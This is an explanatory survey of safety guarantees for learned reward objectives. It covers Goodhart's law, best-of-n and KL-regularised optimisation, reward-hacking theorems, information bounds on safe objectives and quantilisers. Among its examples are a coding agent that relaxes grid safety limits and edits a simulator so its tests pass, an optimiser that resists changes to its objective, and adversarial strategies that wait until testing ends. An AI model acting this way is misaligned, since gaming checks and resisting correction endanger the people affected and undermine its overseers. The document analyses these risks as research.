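# How strong an optimiser should safety guarantees for a learned objective assume?

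## Learned objectives, optimisers and the form of a safety guarantee

A learned objective is a scoring rule that a computer system learns from examples, rather than a formula that a programmer writes. AI developers use one when they want something that people can recognise but cannot specify, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. The most familiar kind is the reward model, a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a score meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers then adjust a language model, or search through its outputs, to get high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

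A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements, so it always contains errors, and the harm they do depends on how hard the optimiser searches. A light search mostly finds answers that really are better, but a heavy search also finds answers that the model overrates. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

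Safety researchers would like to prove that a system which optimises a slightly wrong objective will still do acceptably well by the right one. Every such guarantee assumes something about how hard the system optimises and by what method, and researchers disagree about what to assume. Some want a guarantee that holds against any optimiser. Others would accept one that covers a system that samples from the top of a trusted distribution, stays close to a reference system, or adjusts how hard it optimises to the known error in its objective. There is also a case for considering only the optimisers that training actually produces.

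### From comparisons to a policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a typical set-up. A language model already trained on human-written demonstrations writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one. Many such comparisons form the training data for the reward model, which is also a language model, with an extra output that gives a single number.

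To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It supposes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the judges' choices. The comparisons cover answers that the starting model tends to write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to other answers.

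The true reward is the score that an outcome deserves by the designers' real preferences. Nobody fully observes it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls it the gold reward and makes this the starting assumption of its model. The proxy reward is the learned or written score that the system optimises instead. A policy is a rule or model that gives the probability of each action or answer, and the reference policy is the starting or trusted policy from which one measures change. Regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy obtained.

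Reinforcement learning optimises the proxy by adjusting the policy's parameters to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Each update builds on the last, so the policy can move far from where it started. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy, without changing its parameters, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Either method can reach overoptimisation, where more proxy reward brings less true reward. In practice, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a training run looks healthy and its reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

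### How far a policy has moved

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each answer the new policy gives, we divide the answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the new policy's answers, measured in nats. It is zero when the policies agree.

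The chi-squared divergence subtracts one from the same ratio, squares the result and averages it over the reference policy's answers. (Some authors halve it.) Squaring makes the divergence far more sensitive to large ratios than taking the logarithm does. If a policy makes one answer a thousand times more likely than the reference policy does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 7, while the squared term is about a million before averaging.

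A common form of reinforcement learning maximises average proxy reward minus b times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where b sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution, stated in the introduction to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), is to multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / b), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A large b leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged, and as b shrinks, probability concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy reward.

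Real training only approximates that solution, but the formula is convenient for analysis, and Aouad and colleagues use it as an idealised model of KL-regularised training.

Optimisation power is how far a search can move behaviour towards high proxy reward. An early measure, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least that good, the optimisation power is ten bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats the share as a probability under some default distribution, which the reference policy can supply. Other measures are the proxy reward attained, the number of draws n, and the fraction of answers that the search keeps.

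The KL divergence ties several of these together. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as the measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and gives a simple case: if a system samples until an answer falls in some chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Keeping the top tenth therefore costs ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-10 does something like keeping the top tenth, so one might guess the same cost. The usual formula comes out a little lower:

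KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ranking the reference policy's answers by proxy reward gives each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), scaled so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u to the power n. Its density at u is therefore n times u to the power n − 1. Because a single draw has density 1, this is also the probability ratio between the two policies, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the highest of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

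Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier work treated it as an identity. The derivation assumes a continuum of answers with no ties. If a model instead has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, more draws can at most make the good output certain. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, as is normally the case for long passages of text.

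These measures may rank two methods differently. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence for a similar effect.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between proxy and goal. Most later writing uses their names for these mechanisms.

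Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a random error, a search for high proxy values selects partly for true reward and partly for lucky errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height. Tall players are better on average, but the chosen team will be worse than expected if ability is assumed to rise in step with height. When the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the fraction of any gain in proxy reward that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain but cannot produce overoptimisation on its own, because more proxy reward never brings less true reward.

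El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure of a goal depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter under optimisation, makes Goodhart's law more likely to hold.

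In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Answer length is a plausible example in reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, however long they get, and a strong search will find answers that are far longer than is useful. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in true reward in their experiments.

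Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one does not make it rain. A teacher who alters students' marks raises the measure of learning without increasing how much they learn.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem can also arise with only one system and one score, because a large enough space of possibilities is bound to contain some candidates that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, and a powerful search can find them. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak for this, so they advised caution in extrapolating from their curves.

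Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of failure tend to appear in order as optimisation power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rough remark without proof, and exceptions are easy to find (the umbrella example fails at the first attempt). Extremal failure may give no sign under weak optimisation, and adversarial failure is even less likely to, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. If that is right, good behaviour under a weak optimiser is poor evidence for a guarantee about a strong one.

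### What a guarantee says

Nearly all guarantees in this field have the same form: if the proxy's error on given data is at most a specified amount, then every optimiser in a given class achieves at least a specified level of true reward. The conclusion can instead be an upper bound on regret, which is equivalent once the best available policy is fixed.

Enlarging the class of optimisers that a safety guarantee covers can lower the true reward it guarantees but never raise it, because the guarantee must hold for the worst member of the class. If the class contains only the reference policy, the guarantee is easy to prove but useless, because it allows no improvement on that policy.

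Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, supply a clean instance. Their measure of error is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on answers drawn from the reference policy; call its square root e. Their class is best-of-n for a given n. They compare the result with any better policy one cares to name, and describe that policy by its coverage coefficient C, the average, over the better policy's own answers, of the ratio between its probabilities and the reference policy's. C is small when the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is large enough relative to C, then up to constant factors the regret is at most

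R × C × ln(R/e) / n + e × √n.

The term with n in the denominator is the loss from drawing too few answers, which may miss the good ones. The term with √n is the loss from drawing too many, since every extra draw is another chance to pick up an answer that the proxy badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does lose about e × √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the growing term. The same reward model, with the same measured error, therefore has a good guarantee for moderate n and no useful one for very large n.

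### A thousand answers

A small example shows the dependence on the optimiser. Suppose a reference policy gives 1,000 answers with equal probability. For 999 of them, the proxy reward equals the true reward, and these rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The remaining answer has a proxy reward of 1.1, the highest of all, and a true reward of −10. The proxy is off by 11.1 on that answer, so its mean absolute error over all 1,000 is about 0.011. A tester who draws 100 answers from the reference policy has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing the bad one.

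The reference policy's average true reward is (999 × 0.5 − 10)/1,000, or 0.49. Best-of-10 draws the bad answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, just under 1 per cent, and always picks it when it does. Otherwise it returns the best of ten sound answers, which has an average true reward of 0.91. Its overall average is therefore 0.99 × 0.91 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.80.

The top 10 per cent consists of the bad answer and the 99 best sound ones, whose true reward averages 0.95. Sampling from these at random gives an expected true reward of (99 × 0.95 − 10)/100, or 0.84. With best-of-1,000, the chance of drawing the bad answer rises to 63 per cent and the expected true reward falls to about −6. Full maximisation always picks the bad answer. The table also includes policies obtained by reweighting each probability by exp(proxy/b).

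| Optimiser | Chance of the bad answer | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighting, b = 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Top-10% sampling | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 9 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 1.06 | −5.96 | 5.87 | 461 |
| Reweighting, b = 0.01 | 99.95% | 1.10 | −9.99 | 6.90 | 998 |
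| Full maximisation | 100% | 1.10 | −10 | 6.91 | 999 |

Proxy reward rises from 0.91 to 1.06 between best-of-10 and best-of-1,000 while true reward drops by almost seven points, so the proxy does not reveal the decline. True reward is highest here at nine draws, and from 46 draws onwards it is lower than with no optimisation.

The true reward depends on the method of optimisation as well as the amount. Reweighting with b = 0.1 and best-of-10 have almost the same proxy reward and KL divergence, but the true reward is 0.61 for reweighting and 0.80 for best-of-10. Best-of-n uses only the rank of each answer, so the size of the bad answer's lead makes no difference. Exponential reweighting responds to the size of the score, so a lead of 0.1 over the best sound answer multiplies the bad answer's relative weight by exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7.

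Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so its probability of returning any given answer is at most n times that answer's probability under the reference policy. The mean absolute error under best-of-n is therefore at most n times the error under the reference policy. For n = 10 this bound is 0.111, which guarantees a true reward of at least 0.911 − 0.111 = 0.80, almost exactly what best-of-10 gets. For n = 1,000 the bound is 11.1, and the guaranteed reward is about −10.

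The choice of error measure matters too. The root-mean-square error of the same proxy is 0.35, about thirty times the mean absolute error, because squaring gives the single large mistake more weight. Huang and colleagues use an inequality in which the average error under a new policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference policy times the square root of one plus the (unhalved) chi-squared divergence. For full maximisation, the bound is 0.351 × √1,000, or 11.1, which is exactly the maximiser's error.

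All seven policies in the table share the same proxy and error figure. A guarantee based only on that error, with no assumption about the optimiser, could not rule out a result as bad as −10.

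## The view that a guarantee should hold against any optimiser

In the thousand-answer example, the result depends on how hard the system searches. On one view, safety should never depend on this, so a guarantee should cover the strongest conceivable optimiser. Nobody would then have to predict how powerful a future system will be or which search method it will use.

### The omnipotence test

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents this view as a thought experiment in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He asks how an AI system would behave if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. Its design passes the test if the system would still behave well, or at least fail safely, for instance by pausing to consult its users. If the system would foreseeably do harm with unlimited power, Yudkowsky wants the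 designers to treat that as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power.

One reason for this view is that people cannot be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced system's abilities. A safety argument that relies on the system never learning some fact, or never having some option, depends on a guess about that limit. Yudkowsky compares this to a rocket whose software would crash, and whose engines would explode, if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, NASA's engineers would fix the program, since a fault in one odd case usually means that the program mishandles some more general case.

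Yudkowsky also argues that if such a system is searching for a way round a security measure, something has already gone wrong, even if the designers are sure the search will find nothing. They wrote the program and could have had it use the computing power for something else.

This view changes which precautions count as adequate. Having programmers watch for unexpected gains in capability and press a pause button works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the system detect the gain itself and wait for approval. Similarly, a list of permitted kinds of plan is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a strange new option stays off limits until somebody reviews it. Estimates of the system's real abilities are still useful, but only for a second line of defence, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals in case the system does look for a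 way to communicate.

Under this test, developers cannot defend a learned objective by arguing that the optimiser will never find the answers the reward model misjudges. The proxy in the thousand-answer example fails the test, even if the developers plan to use nothing stronger than best-of-10.

### Twice the largest error

A simple piece of mathematics shows what would satisfy this view. Call a policy's expected true reward its true value and its expected proxy reward its proxy value, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every policy. Let B be the policy with the highest true value and M the policy with the highest proxy value, which a perfect maximiser would find. The regret of M is

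true(B) − true(M) = [true(B) − proxy(B)] + [proxy(B) − proxy(M)] + [proxy(M) − true(M)].

The true and proxy values of B differ by at most e, as do those of M, and proxy(B) − proxy(M) is at most zero because no policy has a higher proxy value than M. The regret is therefore at most 2e. It can be arbitrarily close to 2e, because the proxy may underrate B by e and overrate M by e, leaving M's proxy value only slightly higher than B's.

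The guarantee also covers weaker optimisers. If a policy's proxy value is d below the highest possible, its regret is at most 2e + d. Any policy with a higher proxy value than the reference policy has a true value at most 2e below the reference policy's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a similar lemma for any two policies. If e is small, developers could therefore optimise as hard as they liked.

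The difficulty is that the condition must hold for every policy. For any answer, some policy gives it every time, so the proxy has to be within e of the true reward on every answer. In the thousand-answer example, the one bad answer makes e equal to 11.1. The bound on regret is then 22.2, and the maximiser's actual regret is 11. The mean absolute error of 0.011 does not enter the calculation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-fragment answers, so nobody can check them one by one.

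Statisticians call the stronger requirement uniform convergence. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies how to estimate the value of policies from stored data, and distinguishes an accurate estimate for one policy from a limit on the largest error across a class of policies. Its estimates are based on counts of what followed each action in each situation, so they give no information about actions missing from the data.

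Accuracy on a test set is a much weaker property. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, it holds only for the distribution that produced the test data, and optimising the reward function changes that distribution. The raw numerical distance between two reward functions is no better. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. STARC distances remove differences that cannot affect the ranking, rescale both functions to a common size, and measure what remains. In finite environments, they give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst regret that any amount of optimisation can cause. A small STARC distance is therefore what this view needs, but calculating it requires the true reward function,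 which nobody has.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that more data of the usual kind need not help. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons and d features, the error in the estimated weights then shrinks roughly as √(d/n) when measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. But for every n above one, there are cases where the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1. An answer that rarely appears in the comparisons adds almost nothing to the measured error, so its estimated reward can be far too high, and a maximiser then chooses it. Zhu and colleagues correct this by lowering the scores of poorly represented answers, which works if the data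 cover the answers that a good policy would give.

### Proxies that no search can exploit

Another way to make the optimiser irrelevant is to find a proxy that never ranks a worse policy above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no step that raises proxy value can lower true value. The definition assumes nothing about the path of the search, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and often stops at suboptimal policies.

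Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not. If policies can also choose at random, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show this for any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that one can adjust the policies there slightly in every direction without leaving the set. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

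The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in how often each situation and action occurs under it. The value is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward multiplied by that frequency, with later visits counting for less. Policies can be pictured as points on a map, and each reward function as a flat surface above it. Unless two surfaces slope in the same direction or one of them is level, some step on the map goes up on one and down on the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out such a step, because that set also contains an open region.

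This is a very strict standard. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The proxy ranks all three correctly, so a maximiser gives the best answer. But a policy that gives the best answer 55 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 0.55 on both measures. It is worse than always giving the middle answer by proxy reward but better by true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Choosing the middle answer over this policy would lose 0.05 in true reward.

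Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They are particularly uneasy that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem. A search is unlikely to find such policies. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by accident. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), counts a proxy as hackable only if maximising it gives less true reward than the reference policy does.

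For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem (the policies must not all lie on one line of the map) and extends the impossibility result to a system's beliefs about how its environment works. On large policy sets, an imperfect world model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even when the reward function is perfect, and restricting the system to a finite set does not in general prevent this.

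These theorems rule out a guarantee of no mistakes, but they don't rule out the 2e guarantee, which allows small mistakes. In the three-answer case, e is 0.1, so regret could never exceed 0.2.

### Leaving something out

Showing that strong optimisation does serious damage requires an argument about the size of the errors. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make such an argument for objectives that omit something people care about. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

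If the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them further, put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its proxy reward.

That need not be a disaster if the floor is high enough, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss is unbounded. Their main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value and uses more resources. If this holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, fully optimising any incomplete proxy lowers true reward below any given level, whatever route the system takes to the optimum. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy can be optimised along a route that keeps returning to an acceptable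 state.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a true reward of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the proxy increases, the system may pass through a state with 5 for every attribute and a true reward of 20, the highest possible. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, for a true reward of 14.1, lower than at the start.

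How well the theorem applies to reward models depends on what they omit. A model trained on human comparisons usually learns something about every quality the judges can see, so the theorem applies best to qualities they cannot see, such as long-term effects on users.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that strong optimisers are dangerous. They estimate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a perfect maximiser can pursue it safely.

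Their theorem concerns objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. An outcome is a full record of what happens. For a coding agent, it would include all future requests, data and test logs. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer must fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment. The system then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

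To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If instead a superintelligent robot maximises the score from an untrained reward model, it rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two cases. (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later revised both reference points.)

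One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. As a proxy for good performance, it is scored on the number of power cuts and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits to reduce the number of cuts and alters the simulator so the code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes to the code would have been much safer, because it could hardly get a change accepted. The designers can add a rule against this trick, but there are too many others to list in advance.

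The theorem also needs a measure of how much the system can control outcomes. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. A very detailed outcome has very low attainability, because in most environments no policy leads to exactly that outcome.

Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome and t the threshold for catastrophe. Let u be the expected true reward from maximising an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. If expected performance is at least t, the proxy must carry at least

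D(t, u) / a

bits of information about the true reward, where

D(t, u) = t × log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u)).

D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability u. For a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed value of 0.01, D is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or 2.33 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must therefore carry about 2.3 million bits. If the system could construct such a proxy from a fixed-length message, that message must be at least that long.

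### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being safe, independently of the others, and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

We get the same situation if we sort all the outcomes at random into a million bins and then draw one bin, whose contents are the attainable outcomes. The system chooses the outcome in that bin with the highest proxy reward. The designer wrote the proxy before the draw, so for the system's choice to be safe half the time, a safe outcome must have the highest proxy reward in about half the bins.

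With no information, the top outcome in a bin is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits. Information about one bin doesn't help with another, so a million bins need at least 2.33 million bits. If the proxy does better in some bins than in others but still averages 0.5, the minimum is higher. The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan with a separate entry for each of a million situations.

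The table shows how the requirement changes with the inputs.

| Highest attainability | Threshold | Uninformed value | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.5 million bits | 690 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 9.0 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
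| One in a trillion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

The requirement depends most on attainability. It grows a thousandfold if attainability is a thousand times smaller, but less than fourfold if the uninformed value is ten thousand times smaller. The figure of 2.3 million bits is not prohibitive in itself, since it is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the amount of plain text in a short novel. But a judge's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so designers with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

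Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach even one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed value would have to be around 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is conceivable if nearly all outcomes resemble random noise on a screen. But a very short rule against noise would then exclude almost all of them, and the theorem doesn't allow such a rule because it assumes each outcome's reward is independent of the others.

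### The assumptions behind the number

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the theorem. People who dislike one blackout will dislike most others, and a reward model is useful only because it generalises from the examples it has seen.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into groups, with the same true reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of a whole group, meaning the highest probability of reaching any of its members. They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, and each policy leads to one definite outcome, a group is no easier to reach than a single member.

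The conclusion depends on that step. Suppose each group has a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, at least one outcome in a given group is attainable in 63 per cent of environments, and the requirement drops to less than four bits. Real cases must lie in between, and a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and its safety limits stay in place" looks easy for a capable system to reach in most environments. The theorem therefore proves that safe objectives can take an extremely large number of bits to specify, but whether they do depends on facts about real environments that nobody has measured.

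The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the objective is a poor way to use a capable system. The designer could give feedback while the system acts, and the system could ask the designer questions when uncertain and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. The designer would then not need to write the whole contingency plan in advance.

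Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can work in their model. At each step, the designer chooses a proxy that covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. True reward then rises until the most important attributes all matter about equally, provided that the system wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between updates. If the system can also leave the omitted attributes untouched, a variant of the method reaches the best possible state. But the designer must be able to change the objective, and a system pursuing the current proxy may have a reason to prevent that.

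Finally, the theorem applies to a perfect maximiser with complete knowledge of its environment. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters fixed, and such models may not be maximisers at all. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

### Goldilocks' law

The same paper proves that a weaker optimiser can do some good with a very poor objective, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They begin with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences, and choose among them at random. The system then maximises proxy value under the usual KL penalty for departing from that starting distribution. The optimisation pressure, λ, is 1/b, so a higher λ means a weaker penalty. For any information budget above zero bits, some proxy within that budget and some positive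 λ give a higher expected true reward than the starting distribution does. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

In the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small positive number and adding random noise. Making that number smaller brings the proxy's information about the true reward as close to zero as one likes. When the optimisation pressure λ is zero, the slope of expected true reward with respect to λ is that number multiplied by the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Both factors are positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must increase expected true reward.

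This does not provide a way to choose λ. The proof establishes only the direction of the first step, not how large the improvement is or how far it continues. It also uses a specially constructed proxy whose errors are independent of the true reward, and a real reward model may have worse kinds of error.

The thousand-answer example has a Goldilocks zone too. Under exponential reweighting, true reward rises from 0.49 to a peak of about 0.72 when b is near 0.18. Once b falls below about 0.08, true reward is lower than with no optimisation. As before, we cannot tell from proxy reward where to stop.

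### A standard that no objective can meet

One objection to this view is that the standard is too strict to be useful. If no realistic objective is safe under unlimited optimisation, careful and careless reward models both fail the standard, and developers cannot use it to choose between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell encounter an extreme case. They let a person watch the system and switch it off at any time, but assume nothing about how it behaves except that proxy reward rises. In the worst case, the system slightly increases an attribute included in the proxy while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one. The best plan against that possibility is to switch the system off immediately and gain nothing.

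A commenter on the Arbital article raised a related doubt about systems made of several parts, calling it "pretty ambitious" to require safety even if one part becomes omniscient while the others do not. The commenter did not expect large differences in power to arise unnoticed. If designers can say fairly precisely how small the difference must be, they have less reason to prepare for an unlimited one. Yudkowsky replied that the system should then detect when one part gets too far ahead and either limit that part or shut down safely.

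That reply works because the omnipotence test applies to the entire design. A system that stops when its abilities exceed what people have approved can pass, even if perfectly maximising its reward model would be dangerous. On this reading, the impossibility results give designers a reason to stop looking for safety in the objective alone. Skalse and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deployment. The alternatives they list to maximising a reward include imitating people and using quantilisers, which choose at random from the better part of a trusted distribution.

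However, a design that depends on stopping in time needs a way to detect dangerous capability and a mechanism that a very capable system cannot defeat. The 2e bound and the theorems about objectives provide neither, so the designer still has to prove that the limit will hold when the system is strong.

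## The view that the system should sample from the top of a trusted distribution

A designer can limit optimisation through the rule the system uses to choose actions, so that nothing has to detect dangerous capability and step in. The best-known such rule is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-ranked actions in a distribution the designers already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, introduced it in a 2015 forum post and a 2016 workshop paper.

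The trusted distribution might give each action the probability that a person would take it. For a language model, it could be the reference policy. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, describes a quantiliser based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The proxy steers the system towards better results than people usually get, while the distribution keeps it away from strategies that hardly anyone would try.

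### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose total probability under the trusted distribution is q. It then divides their probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and draws an action from the resulting distribution.

Suppose people choose action A 5 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 80 per cent, and the proxy ranks them in that order. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of all of A's probability and a third of B's. The quantiliser therefore chooses A and B half the time each and never chooses C.

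With q = 1, the system imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero probability in the trusted distribution.

### The cost guarantee

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser keeps all, some or none of D(a) and divides what it keeps by q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

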